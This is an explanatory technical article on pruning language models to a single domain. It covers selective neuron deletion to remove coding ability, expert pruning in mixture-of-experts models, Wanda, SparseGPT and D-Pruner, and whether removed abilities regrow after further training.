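# Pruning language models to a single domain: how much other ability is removed, and whether it can be regrown

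## What it means to prune a language model to one domain

Pruning a neural network means deleting parts of it after training, or fixing those parts at zero. Engineers have pruned networks for decades to make them smaller and faster. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, give them a particular reason to prune, since a general model holds far more knowledge than any one application needs. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) that a coding assistant has a large amount of knowledge that is useless for coding.

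Pruning to a single domain exploits this surplus. A developer picks a target domain, such as medicine or Python programming, works out which parts of the model matter least for it, and deletes them. Some researchers instead pick a domain that the model should not know, find the parts that serve it, and delete those. Either way, the deletions rarely remove exactly the intended abilities. The pruned model may lose abilities that nobody meant to remove, or keep some that its developers believed were gone, and later training may restore part of what it lost.

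### The parts that can go

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to its values. Inside a layer, attention heads move information between tokens, so that "bank" after "river" gets a different representation from "bank" after "savings". A feed-forward block then processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's list by a matrix to get several thousand intermediate values, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the original length. Each intermediate value is the activation of one neuron on that token. The entries in these matrices are the model's weights, which training adjusts.

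Unstructured pruning removes individual weights scattered through the matrices, so it can spare the few useful weights of a mostly useless neuron. But the matrices keep their shape and fill up with zeros in no regular pattern. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* that such a model needs specialised hardware and software to run efficiently. Structured pruning removes whole units (neurons, attention heads, layers) and leaves a smaller model that ordinary chips can run efficiently.

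*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues, 2026) deletes a neuron by cutting one row from each of the two matrices that feed it and one column from the matrix that takes its output. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) instead sets the neuron's weights to zero and keeps the matrices the same size. The model behaves the same either way, but only cutting saves memory. Dropping a whole layer is cruder, but the model still runs because each layer only adds to the token's list of numbers, and the next layer receives the list without that addition.

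Sparsity is the share of a model's weights, neurons, layers or experts that a developer has removed, and a sparsity figure means little unless the reader knows which of these was counted. Siam and colleagues removed 35% of the feed-forward neurons but no attention heads from a model with 7 billion weights, and its memory use fell by about 26%, from 14.26 to 10.56 gigabytes.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

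A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses many small feed-forward networks, called experts, in place of a single feed-forward block. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, has 256 experts in a layer. For each token, a component called the router selects a few experts to run.

*Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) writes the procedure out. The router multiplies the token's list of numbers by a small matrix and so gives every expert a score, s. The k experts with the highest scores run. The layer turns their scores into proportions that add up to one, by the formula

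α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j),

where the sum covers only the chosen experts. The layer's output is then the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by its α.

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 on some token, and k is two. A and B run, with proportions of 0.73 and 0.27. If pruning removes A, the router selects B and C, with proportions of 0.62 and 0.38. Expert C, which did not run on this token before, now supplies more than a third of the mixture.

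*REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) derives the error caused by deleting an expert. The larger component is the difference between what the deleted expert would have contributed and what its replacement contributes; the rest comes from the changed proportions in which the remaining experts are mixed. The error arises only on tokens for which the router would have chosen the deleted expert, so if an expert never runs on medical text, removing it leaves the layer's output on medical text unchanged. This makes MoE models look well suited to pruning to a domain. Developers can also slice experts out of the stored model, as *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) describes, which makes the file smaller. Masking the experts while the model runs would not.

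### Scoring the parts

A pruning method needs an importance score for each part of the network, which *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) defines as a number showing how much the network will degrade without that part. The score that takes the least computation is the size of the weights, which *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026) uses to rank attention heads. Because this score requires no data, it is the same whether the target domain is medicine or law.

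Domain pruning starts from calibration data, a small sample of text that the developer runs through the model to see which parts matter. During an ordinary run, most methods record how strongly a neuron activates, how often the router chooses an expert and what proportion it assigns to that expert, or how steeply the prediction error would change with a given weight. Deleting each part in turn and measuring how much worse the model predicts the sample would test importance directly, but it takes too long on a large model.

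The score of Siam and colleagues shows how a domain enters the calculation. They ran 800 prompts from the target domain (grade-school mathematics for one group of models, Python code for another) and 800 from each of two unrelated sources, reading-comprehension questions and everyday conversation. For each neuron they computed

S = (mean activation on target text − mean activation on other text) / standard deviation over all prompts,

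and then deleted the neurons with the lowest S. The authors acknowledge a weakness in this. A neuron with an activation of 0.5 on the target and 0.8 elsewhere has the same difference as one with 0.1 and 0.4, so the two may get the same score, although the target task makes far more use of the former. As the sparsity rises, moderately useful neurons of this kind go too.

Wu and colleagues argue that calibration text from a single domain biases the scores toward that domain's features and can harm the model elsewhere. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a mild version of this bias in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Calibrating on mathematics gave the best mathematics score, and calibrating on general web text gave the best score on a broad knowledge test. They count the bias as a defect because they wanted a general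 model, but a developer who wants a specialist model relies on it.

### Keeping a domain and removing one

Pruning to keep a domain means keeping the parts of the model that score highest on that domain and deleting the rest. In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) score DeepSeek-R1's experts on 25 examples from a domain and keep the top half or top quarter in each layer. The ranking uses no text from other domains. The loss of off-domain ability (what the model can do outside the target domain) is a by-product, and its size depends on how many parts the other domains share with the target.

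Pruning to remove a domain means deleting the parts of a model that serve that domain. It uses a forget set of text, on which performance should fall, and a retain set, on which performance should be maintained. Pochinkov and Schoots divide each neuron's importance on the forget set by its importance on the retain set and delete the neurons with the highest ratio.

Neurons that serve more than one domain cause different problems when a developer prunes to keep a domain and when they prune to remove one. If a neuron matters for both code and ordinary prose, a developer who prunes to keep code will keep it, and some ability in prose will survive. A developer who prunes to remove code must either delete the neuron and damage the prose, or keep it and leave some coding ability in place. If most neurons are shared in this way, neither kind of pruning can separate the domains cleanly, however good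 the scores are. Michaud and colleagues write that skills often do not sit in any particular set of components that one could prune.

### Why developers want narrower models

Most authors prune to save memory and time. According to Dong and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 750 gigabytes even in a compact 8-bit format, so it needs two servers with eight high-end chips each. Memory is a particular problem for MoE models because every expert has to stay in memory in case the router chooses it, even though only a few run for each token. In ordinary models the gain in speed can be modest. The 35% cut by Siam and colleagues raised output from 35.8 to 42.7 tokens a second.

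Fewer authors are motivated by safety. Michaud and colleagues suggest that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities, such as those relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and may be easier to understand and verify. More speculatively, they argue that a system needs a wide range of skills to operate autonomously in the world, so an ecosystem of narrow tools might lower the risk of people losing control of AI. Pochinkov and Schoots present removing high-risk skills as a precaution against misuse and against models whose goals diverge from their users'. They chose coding for their experiments because it is a powerful skill with excellent datasets and little risk in a research setting, and they expect the method to carry over to harmful skills such as manipulation.

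Whether pruning has succeeded depends on its purpose. Pruning a medical model to fit onto one server can succeed even if the model can still write computer viruses, but pruning it for safety has failed if that ability remains. Researchers who prune to save memory often test ability outside the domain briefly or not at all. Michaud and colleagues, whose work has a safety motive, acknowledge that they did not test their pruned digit classifiers and language models outside the chosen domain either.

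### Three questions and their controls

Three questions apply to every case of domain pruning: how the developers chose which parts to delete, how much ability the model lost outside the wanted domain, and whether further training restored that ability. Each question has an easy answer that can mislead, and a control that guards against it.

Trained networks are quite redundant, so a model that does well after losing a tenth of its neurons might have done as well after losing any other tenth. Comparing it with a random-pruning baseline, a model that lost the same amount at random, shows how much the scores used to choose what to remove contributed. Siam and colleagues ran this baseline with two random draws. They also ran a reverse test, deleting the neurons that scored highest on the target task, and the models collapsed after losing about 10% of their neurons. The baseline should also get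 any further training the scored model gets, because Michaud and colleagues found that a moderate amount of it erased the advantage of scored pruning over random pruning.

Dong and colleagues deleted three quarters of DeepSeek-R1's experts at random. The pruned model scored zero on seven of their eight tests and 26.09% on the eighth, GPQA, a set of four-option science questions on which guessing yields 25%.

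Examiners met this problem long ago. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the usual remedy: FS = R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options. On a four-option test a blind guesser gets about one answer right for every three wrong, so the rule takes off one point for every three wrong answers. Here it is on an invented test of 100 four-option questions, with every question answered:

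| Model | Right | Wrong | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 76 | 24 | 76 − 24/3 = 68 |
| After pruning | 40 | 60 | 40 − 60/3 = 20 |
| Blind guessing | 25 | 75 | 25 − 75/3 = 0 |

The pruned model has lost a little under half of its ability in the subject by the raw scores, but 71% by the corrected scores. When the model answers every question, the correction for guessing amounts to (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the share of right answers and c is the share expected from chance. Among recent AI benchmarks, *MuseBench* (2026), which tests understanding of audiovisual arts, uses this formula, while *STEER-ME* (2025), which tests microeconomic reasoning, uses the form of the correction that subtracts a fraction of a point for each wrong answer.

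The correction assumes that a test-taker either knows an answer or guesses blindly, but Frary shows that someone who can rule out one option in four still gains from guessing. It also does not remove luck. On 100 four-option questions, a blind guesser will usually get between 17 and 33 right, so a corrected score below about 11 may be due to chance alone. For models that answer every question, the correction changes the apparent size of the gaps between them but not their order, and those gaps are used to measure how much a model has lost.

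After pruning, developers often use recovery training to regain lost performance, usually on the target domain. Regrowth is the return of a removed ability through later training, whether intended or not. A low score on an ability right after pruning is therefore weak evidence that the ability is permanently gone. To check, researchers can train the pruned model further and test the ability again.

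Work on unlearning gives reason to insist on this. Unlearning tries to make a model forget chosen material, usually by adjusting weights without deleting any. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews earlier findings that even a little training on the forgotten material can quickly restore it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), one model's score on such material fell from 78.90 to 0.00 after unlearning and returned to 78.21 after relearning. Training on unrelated material can also restore what was forgotten. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), general instruction data, added to repair the model's question-answering, also brought back news text that the model had supposedly forgotten.

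Deletion might last longer because the weights are gone, but a network with enough remaining capacity can also relearn a subject from scratch. The amount of retraining helps distinguish this relearning from the recovery of abilities that pruning left partly intact. In a toy experiment, Michaud and colleagues gave their pruned networks 1,000 more training steps, too few to learn the task from scratch, so any recovery had to come from mechanisms that survived the pruning.

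## Removing coding ability by deleting neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots tested how separable a language model's abilities are by removing coding from models that also handled general text. Pochinkov had sketched the approach in a blog post, *LLM Modularity*. The two then presented it in *Dissecting Large Language Models* at a 2023 workshop, and the full paper followed in 2024. Most earlier pruning methods deleted individual weights, but their method, selective pruning, deleted whole neurons because they wanted to separate abilities rather than make the model sparse.

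### Scoring a neuron

Most neurons are idle most of the time. Pochinkov and Schoots cite earlier work on BERT, an older language model, in which more than 80% of inputs activated fewer than 10% of the feed-forward neurons. They therefore treated zero as a neuron's resting value and tried four ways of measuring how much a neuron does on a dataset. If z is the neuron's activation on one token, and every average runs over all the tokens in the dataset, the four measures are:

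- I_freq = the share of tokens on which z > 0
- I_abs = the mean of |z|
- I_rms = √(mean of z²)
- I_std = √(mean of (z − z̄)²), where z̄ is the neuron's mean activation

The first three measure how a neuron's output departs from zero. The rationale for the standard deviation is that a neuron that always outputs the same large number carries no information about the current token.

The score is the ratio of the neuron's importance on the two sets, with a small constant ε added:

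Score = I(forget set) / (I(retain set) + ε)

The constant stops the score from exploding when a neuron is silent on the retain set.

Take two invented neurons, each with activations on four tokens of code (the forget set) and four tokens of general text (the retain set). Neuron A has 0, 3, 1 and 0 on the code and 0, 0, 0.4 and 0 on the text. Neuron B has 2, 4, 2 and 4 on the code and 2, 3, 2 and 3 on the text. With ε at 0.01, the scores are:

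| Measure | A on code | A on text | A's score | B on code | B on text | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Mean absolute | 1.00 | 0.10 | 9.1 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 1.2 |
| Root mean square | 1.58 | 0.20 | 7.5 | 3.16 | 2.55 | 1.2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.22 | 0.17 | 6.7 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

A is deleted first because it has the higher score on every measure, although B is three times as active on code. Deleting B might hurt coding more, but it would also hurt general text. Frequency doesn't reflect how strongly a neuron activates, so on that measure A scores only slightly higher than B. In the real models, the choice of measure hardly mattered for OPT's feed-forward neurons but mattered a good deal for Galactica's. Mean absolute activation worked most reliably, and Pochinkov and Schoots used it for their main results.

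The constant ε matters for neurons that barely activate. Without it, a neuron with a mean activation of 0.001 on code and zero on text would have an infinite score. With ε at 0.01, its score is 0.1, and the neuron is kept.

Scoring the neurons required only running the model, not training it. Pochinkov and Schoots collected activations over 100,000 next-token predictions and ran all the experiments on a single Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. Larger samples made the pruning more precise but took proportionally longer.

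### Deleting in rounds

In each round they deleted the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, then ran the data through the reduced model to recompute the scores of the remaining neurons. After fifty rounds, no feed-forward neurons were left. They tested the model after each round, so a developer could choose where to stop, for instance when loss on the retain set reaches a chosen limit.

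Scoring once and making a single cut would be quicker, but rescoring helps because other parts of a network can take over a deleted part's job. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had documented this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a model with 7 billion weights. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They then disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it produced on a different prompt. A later attention layer often contributed more to the model's original answer as a result, and late feed-forward layers, which normally dampen the leading answer, dampened it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit (the raw number from which the model computes a token's probability). This happened without any training, because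 the later layers received different input and so computed something different.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads, on general text and in several model families. In their illustration, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but disabling it lowers that logit by only 0.2, so the rest of the network makes up 0.3. The repair was usually partial and varied widely from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

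A single round of scoring can miss a backup of this kind. Suppose neuron C has a mean activation of 1.0 on code and 0.1 on text, while neuron D has 0.1 on both. C scores 9.1 and D scores 0.9, so a developer deletes C and keeps D. If D's activation on code then rises to 0.6, its score rises to 5.5, and a second round of scoring would probably lead the developer to delete it too. A developer who used only the original scores would keep D and leave some coding ability in the model.

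It is less clear how much rescoring helps in practice. The two studies of self-repair disabled attention layers and heads, whereas selective pruning mostly deletes feed-forward neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots compared pruning in a single cut with pruning in rounds on OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion weights. The single cut did slightly better at first, by a margin close to statistical error. It had a problem only at high sparsity, where accuracy on code rose again as the cut grew. Developers who want to keep the model's general ability would stop well before that point, so the comparison gives them little reason to prefer rounds.

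Rescoring did not eliminate these rebounds either. In *LLM Modularity*, Pochinkov describes accuracy rising after several rounds of pruning. One of his guesses is that some neurons suppress a concept, so deleting them makes it accessible again.

### What the pruned models lost

Pochinkov and Schoots tested OPT and Galactica from Meta and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, three families of text-generating models with 125 million to 6.9 billion weights. They also tested RoBERTa, an older model that fills in masked words. The forget set was code from GitHub. The retain set was the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, excluding documents labelled as coming from GitHub. The researchers measured how often the model's top guess for the next token was correct, and they pruned at random for comparison.

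In OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model tested, pruning that reduced accuracy on code by about 35% reduced accuracy on general text by 5%. Further pruning brought the losses to 80% on code and about 20% on general text. These percentages are relative to the unpruned model's accuracy. Code accuracy therefore fell about seven times as much as general accuracy in the first stage of pruning, but only about three times as much in the second. Before pruning, the smaller OPT-1.3B predicted 70.5% of next tokens correctly in code and 51.3% in general text. If OPT-6.7B started near those values, the 80% loss would have left it with about 14% accuracy on code and 41% on general text.

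The same trade-off appears in perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean probability that a model assigns to the correct next token, so higher is worse. At one point in the pruning of OPT-6.7B, perplexity had risen 64-fold on code and doubled on general text. The effect was strongly selective, but a doubling of perplexity is substantial damage to a model that is supposed to keep its general ability.

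The team also pruned attention neurons, the values that an attention head is about to add to a token's list of numbers. To compare the two kinds of neuron, they measured how much more accuracy fell on code than on general text, and took the largest gap at any of the 50 steps. The table gives this gap in percentage points, along with each model's dropout rate, the share of neurons randomly switched off at each training step.

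| Model | Dropout in training | Deleting feed-forward neurons | Deleting attention neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 0.1 | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | none | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 0.1 | 58.3 | 41.5 |

Feed-forward neurons were the better target in three of the four models. Pochinkov and Schoots write that these neurons were marginally better in Pythia too, but attention is ahead there by 0.4 points in their figures. Feed-forward neurons led in Pythia by 1.3 points on a second measure, which counts a guess as correct if the right token is among the top ten and skips the 50 most common tokens. The two therefore seem level in that model. Deleting whole attention heads was much less selective, with gaps of 15 to 19 points on the second measure.

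The gap also makes the method look slightly better than it is. It is taken from the best of 50 steps, chosen after the fact, and it is the same whether code falls 60 points with no loss elsewhere or 80 points with a 20-point loss elsewhere.

Pythia's result surprised Pochinkov and Schoots. They had expected dropout to make networks more redundant, because a network that loses random neurons during training has to cope without any one of them, and this should make its abilities harder to separate. Instead, the models trained with dropout were easier to separate. The researchers now suspect that dropout makes neurons more specific to a task, and they suggest adding it to attention layers during training. Comparing four model families cannot settle whether dropout caused the difference, because OPT, Galactica and Pythia also differ in activation functions, bias terms and training text, and the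 team did not train two otherwise identical models with and without dropout.

Removing Python while keeping coding in general was harder than removing code while keeping general text. In *LLM Modularity*, Pochinkov pruned OPT and Galactica models and plotted accuracy on one dataset against accuracy on the other as pruning went on. He converted the area under the curve to a separability percentage, where zero means that the two accuracies fell in proportion. Separability for code against general text was about 45–65% in the smaller models and 65–75% in the larger ones. For Python against other code, it was 0–20% in the smaller models, where selective pruning was almost indistinguishable from random pruning, and 20–35% in the larger ones. These percentages are not corrected for what random pruning achieves, and some of the overlap comes from the data, since the general code collection includes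 Python files. Still, the result is what we would expect from the ratio score, because a neuron that is equally active on Python and JavaScript scores close to one, so the method cannot use it to separate the two.

Pruning in the other direction, to keep code and remove general text, worked less predictably. The mean absolute activation was no longer the best measure for feed-forward neurons, and some ways of choosing attention neurons did worse than random choice. Pochinkov noticed in the blog post that this kind of pruning seemed to reach a limit even in larger models. He suspects this is because code is full of comments, which a model needs good general English to predict.

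### What next-token accuracy leaves out

None of these experiments asked a pruned model to write a program. They used next-token accuracy as a convenient stand-in for coding ability, and Pochinkov concedes in the blog post that nobody cares about next-token accuracy as a task in its own right. The most common tokens in the Python data include line breaks, brackets and the word "import", which a model can often predict without understanding what the program does. The results also don't show whether pruning removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text in the format of code, a question Pochinkov and Schoots raise and leave open. How accuracy relates to ability is uncertain. A small change in a model's prediction error can accompany a large change in what it can do, so a 5% loss on general text may be worse than it sounds.

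The models were also small and old by 2026 standards, and the largest had 6.9 billion weights. In the blog post, separability rose with model size, which is mildly encouraging for larger models, but the trend was measured only on small ones.

Pochinkov and Schoots tested question answering once, in an experiment on toxic language. They pruned 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons from Meta's 7-billion-weight model Llama-2-7B. The share of toxic comments it generated fell from 1.5% to zero. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options per question, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%, but the model had little measurable knowledge to lose on this test. Guessing alone yields 25%, and after the usual correction for guessing, the score fell from about 11.5% to 10.7%.

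A second pruning step of the same size cut the model's MMLU score to 0%, below the score for guessing, and raised its perplexity above 100,000. Pochinkov and Schoots attribute this collapse to the loss of a few "critical neurons" in the feed-forward layers, perhaps ones with very large activations that affect how the network rescales its values. They saw no collapse when they pruned only attention neurons.

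Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, have since looked for such neurons directly. They added noise to a model's input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and silenced them one by one in that order until the model broke. In Llama-3-8B, silencing five neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 11 to about 1.5 million. One model with 70 billion weights still gave "Paris" a probability of 0.46 as the capital of France after losing two critical neurons, but only 0.000005 after losing a third. Their definition of a neuron includes many more values than the ones selective pruning deletes (more than 1.1 billion in a 72-billion-weight model), so the two sets of critical neurons may not be the same. But the finding suggests why a ratio score can be risky. The score barely depends on absolute size, so a neuron with a mean activation of 100 on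 code and 10 on text gets about the same score as one with 1.0 and 0.1, though deleting the first could do far more harm.

Pochinkov and Schoots did not test whether retraining restores the lost ability. They name a suitable measure, the anamnesis index, which measures how many training steps a model needs to regain its original performance on the forget set. They did not compute it because retraining large models is costly. They hypothesise that pruning is more likely to remove a behaviour than to hide it, but their experiments provide no evidence for or against this. Some newer unlearning work includes retraining in its evaluation. *RepSelect* (2026), for instance, ranks methods by the probability a model gives to the forgotten answers after an attack that tries to teach them again.

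### Adjusting or blocking a skill without deleting neurons

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, think deleting neurons is too imprecise. They examined two neurons in Gemma-2b, a small Google model, that activated strongly on programming keywords and operators but also activated on tokens related to numbers. Deleting such a neuron to remove coding ability would also remove some arithmetic ability, so they developed two methods that act while the model runs and leave its weights unchanged.

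The first method, Neuron Adjust, is the intervention of the title. Li and colleagues run the forget set and the retain set through the model and record each neuron's pre-activation, its value before the non-linear function. They summarise these values as two bell curves, with mean μ_f and standard deviation σ_f on the forget set, and μ_r and σ_r on the retain set. When the model is in use and a neuron takes the value v, the method compares how likely v is under each curve. If v fits the retain curve at least as well, it stays. If it fits the forget curve better, the method replaces it with

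v_new = μ_r − σ_r × (v − μ_f) / σ_f

with probability p_f / (p_f + p_r), where p_f and p_r are the two likelihoods, and otherwise leaves it alone. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on code and 0 on mathematics, with a standard deviation of 1 on each, and takes the value 2.5. The code curve is about twenty times as likely to have produced this value, so with a probability of about 95% the method changes it to −0.5. A plain shift to the retain curve would give +0.5. Li and colleagues flip the value to the other side of the mean as an extra penalty. They apply the method only to the neurons whose two means differ most, between 0.5% and 3% of the total.

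The second method, Key Space Detection, makes the system abstain when a query resembles the forget set. It uses the activations of all the neurons in a feed-forward layer together, just before the final matrix multiplication. Li and colleagues compute each neuron's mean and standard deviation on the forget set and draw a box around the means, extending α standard deviations in each direction. If the activations on a new query fall inside the box, the system returns "Your query is not valid" instead of an answer. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, nearly all the mathematics questions they tried fell inside a box drawn around mathematics at an α of 15, while coding questions began to fall inside only above 20, so a setting between the two separated the subjects.

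Li and colleagues compared both methods with selective pruning on four models, from Gemma-2b to Llama-3-70B. They used the GSM8K benchmark for grade-school mathematics and MBPP for Python programming. Selective pruning removed mathematics and kept coding, but when used to remove coding and keep mathematics, it made the model produce nonsense after deleting only 0.01% of its neurons. They attribute this to neurons that both skills share, but their comparison does not rule out two other explanations. Selective pruning may have deleted critical neurons like those Pochinkov and Schoots found, or the retain set may have been too narrow, since a few thousand mathematics problems exercise much less of the model than the broad sample of text in the original experiments.

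Key Space Detection did best. Li and colleagues used it to block both skills in Llama-3-70B at once:

| Test | Original model | With Key Space Detection |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 47.5% | 8.1% |
| MBPP (Python) | 61.1% | 0.5% |
| MBPP+ (Python, with more test cases) | 51.1% | 0.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.9% | 64.8% |

Neuron Adjust was less precise. When Li and colleagues used it to remove one language from Llama-3-8B and keep six others, it worked well for English, Spanish and Hindi, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also damaged other languages. They ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, so all their numbers are somewhat optimistic.

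Their main objection to pruning is that nobody knows how much it damages a model's overall capability. This is largely right for removing code, because Pochinkov and Schoots checked general ability only through next-token prediction on the Pile. It is less fair to the toxicity experiment, which included an MMLU score, although that score was too close to guessing to show much. The objection also partly applies to the critics' own methods. They acknowledge that Neuron Adjust doesn't guarantee that other abilities are preserved, and that Key Space Detection may block some unknown ones, because the activations for a skill may not form a box-shaped region. They also fitted the boxes to benchmark questions and tested them on questions from the same benchmarks, so the near-zero Python scores don't show whether a coding request phrased differently would fall inside a box.

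A more basic difference for someone worried about misuse is that Key Space Detection leaves the weights that produce code in place. Anyone who has the model's files could switch off the check and restore the model's coding ability without further training.

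## Cutting individual weights with medical, legal or code data

Unstructured pruning removes single weights, so it can in principle separate domains more finely than deleting whole neurons. Most researchers who have tried this aim to preserve one domain. They calibrate on medical, legal or code text, set half of the model's weights to zero, and test how well the pruned model still handles that domain.

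### Scoring a weight by its size and its input

The oldest method deletes the smallest weights, and it works badly on large language models. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, found that a model with 175 billion weights kept its accuracy only until 10% of its weights were deleted this way, and collapsed beyond 30%. Each weight multiplies an input, and some inputs in these models are about 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight can matter more than a large one.

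Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore multiply the two. Their method, Wanda, gives the weight that connects input j to output i the score

S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖,

where ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of input j over all the calibration tokens. Wanda compares only weights that feed the same output and deletes the same share from each group. Sun and colleagues found that this worked better than ranking all the weights in a layer together.

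The calibration text enters through ‖X_j‖. Take four invented weights that feed one output, two of which must go (input sizes here are root mean squares, which give the same ranking):

| Weight | Size | Input on medical text | Medical score | Input on code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 |
| D | 0.2 | 8 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.2 |

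Ranking by size alone keeps A and B. Calibrating on medical text keeps A and D, and calibrating on code keeps A and C. An equal mixture of medical text and code gives C a score of 1.4 and D a score of 1.1, so it keeps A and C and removes D, which the medical calibration kept. Mixing the calibration data doesn't increase the number of weights that can be kept.

Sun and colleagues calibrated their pruning on 128 passages of general web text and tested the pruned models on seven general benchmarks. At 50% sparsity, average accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.2% on LLaMA-7B, but only from 67.0% to 66.7% on LLaMA-65B. The smaller model therefore lost nearly six points without any attempt to specialise it.

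### Adjusting the weights that remain

Wanda leaves the surviving weights as they were. SparseGPT, the method of Frantar and Alistarh, changes them to make up for each deletion. It uses a matrix H that records, for every pair of inputs, how strongly the two vary together on the calibration text. Deleting weight m causes an error of

ε_m = w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm,

provided that the other weights shift by

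δ_m = −(w_m / [H⁻¹]_mm) × (column m of H⁻¹).

The method works through each weight matrix in blocks of 128 columns. In each block it deletes the weights with the smallest errors, then adjusts the weights in the remaining columns before scoring the next block. Frantar and Alistarh used it to prune the 175-billion-weight model to 60% sparsity with a negligible rise in perplexity and no retraining. Sun and colleagues show that ε_m is the square of Wanda's score if the inputs are uncorrelated. Wanda is in effect a version of the method that needs less computation and ignores correlations between inputs.

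Because of those links, adjusting the remaining weights with calibration data from one domain can do more harm elsewhere than deletion alone. Suppose an output has two weights, 0.5 and 0.3, on inputs with a mean square of 1. On code, the two inputs usually rise and fall together, with a mean product of 0.8. SparseGPT deletes the 0.3 and raises the other weight to 0.74, which gives a mean squared error on code of 0.03, compared with 0.09 from deletion alone. If the inputs are unrelated on medical text, the same adjustment raises the error there from 0.09 to 0.15.

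### D-Pruner on medicine and law

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning as a Domain-specific LLM Extractor*, wanted to keep the weights that matter for a domain without losing those that matter for language in general. Their method, D-Pruner, first computes each weight's general importance G on web text, using the SparseGPT error. It then measures the model's next-token loss on domain text and adds a penalty for changing generally important weights:

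L = L_next + λ Σ G_m (w′_m − w_m)²

Here w′_m is the value that one training step would give the weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D-Pruner never takes that step. It only computes the gradient g_m, the rate at which L would change with the weight, and scores the weight by

S_m ≈ |g_m w_m + ½ (g_m w_m)²|,

an estimate of how much L would change if the weight became zero. The penalty enlarges the gradient of weights with a high G, so they are more likely to survive.

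Zhang and colleagues used D-Pruner to prune LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B to 50% sparsity, with 1,000 calibration examples from medical or legal tasks. They compared it with SparseGPT calibrated on both general and domain text. The table leaves out the summarisation tasks, where D-Pruner mostly did best. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each possible answer, so a model that always picks the most common answer scores badly.

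| Model | Medical textbook (perplexity) | MedNLI, medical inference (accuracy, %) | PubMedQA, medical questions (macro-F1) | Legal text (perplexity) | CaseHOLD, court rulings (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unpruned | 5.49 | 37.6 | 23.8 | 2.26 | 28.8 |
| 7B, SparseGPT | 6.39 | 33.5 | 36.2 | 2.62 | 28.4 |
| 7B, D-Pruner | 7.07 | 34.5 | 45.4 | 2.70 | 30.6 |
| 13B, unpruned | 5.20 | 35.0 | 40.5 | 2.12 | 28.9 |
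| 13B, SparseGPT | 5.77 | 34.4 | 52.7 | 2.39 | 28.6 |
| 13B, D-Pruner | 6.30 | 34.9 | 52.9 | 2.40 | 28.3 |

These scores are weak evidence of medical knowledge. MedNLI has three possible answers, and every model scores close to chance. On PubMedQA the pruned models beat the unpruned ones by a wide margin, but deleting half of a model's weights is unlikely to have taught it medicine. Pruning more likely changed which answer the model tends to give. Perplexity is a steadier measure, and on it SparseGPT did better than D-Pruner throughout. Beyond 50% sparsity, the perplexity of a D-Pruner variant that ranks each matrix as a whole rose on the medical textbook from 6.96 to 15.19 at 60% and 223.63 at 70%. SparseGPT also did better overall on BLOOM, another model family.

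Zhang and colleagues did try recovery training, fine-tuning the pruned 7B model on 15,000 medical examples with LoRA, which trains small added matrices. MedNLI accuracy rose from 34.8% to 61.9%, close to the 64.8% that the unpruned model reached after the same training. They did not check whether the training affected abilities outside medicine.

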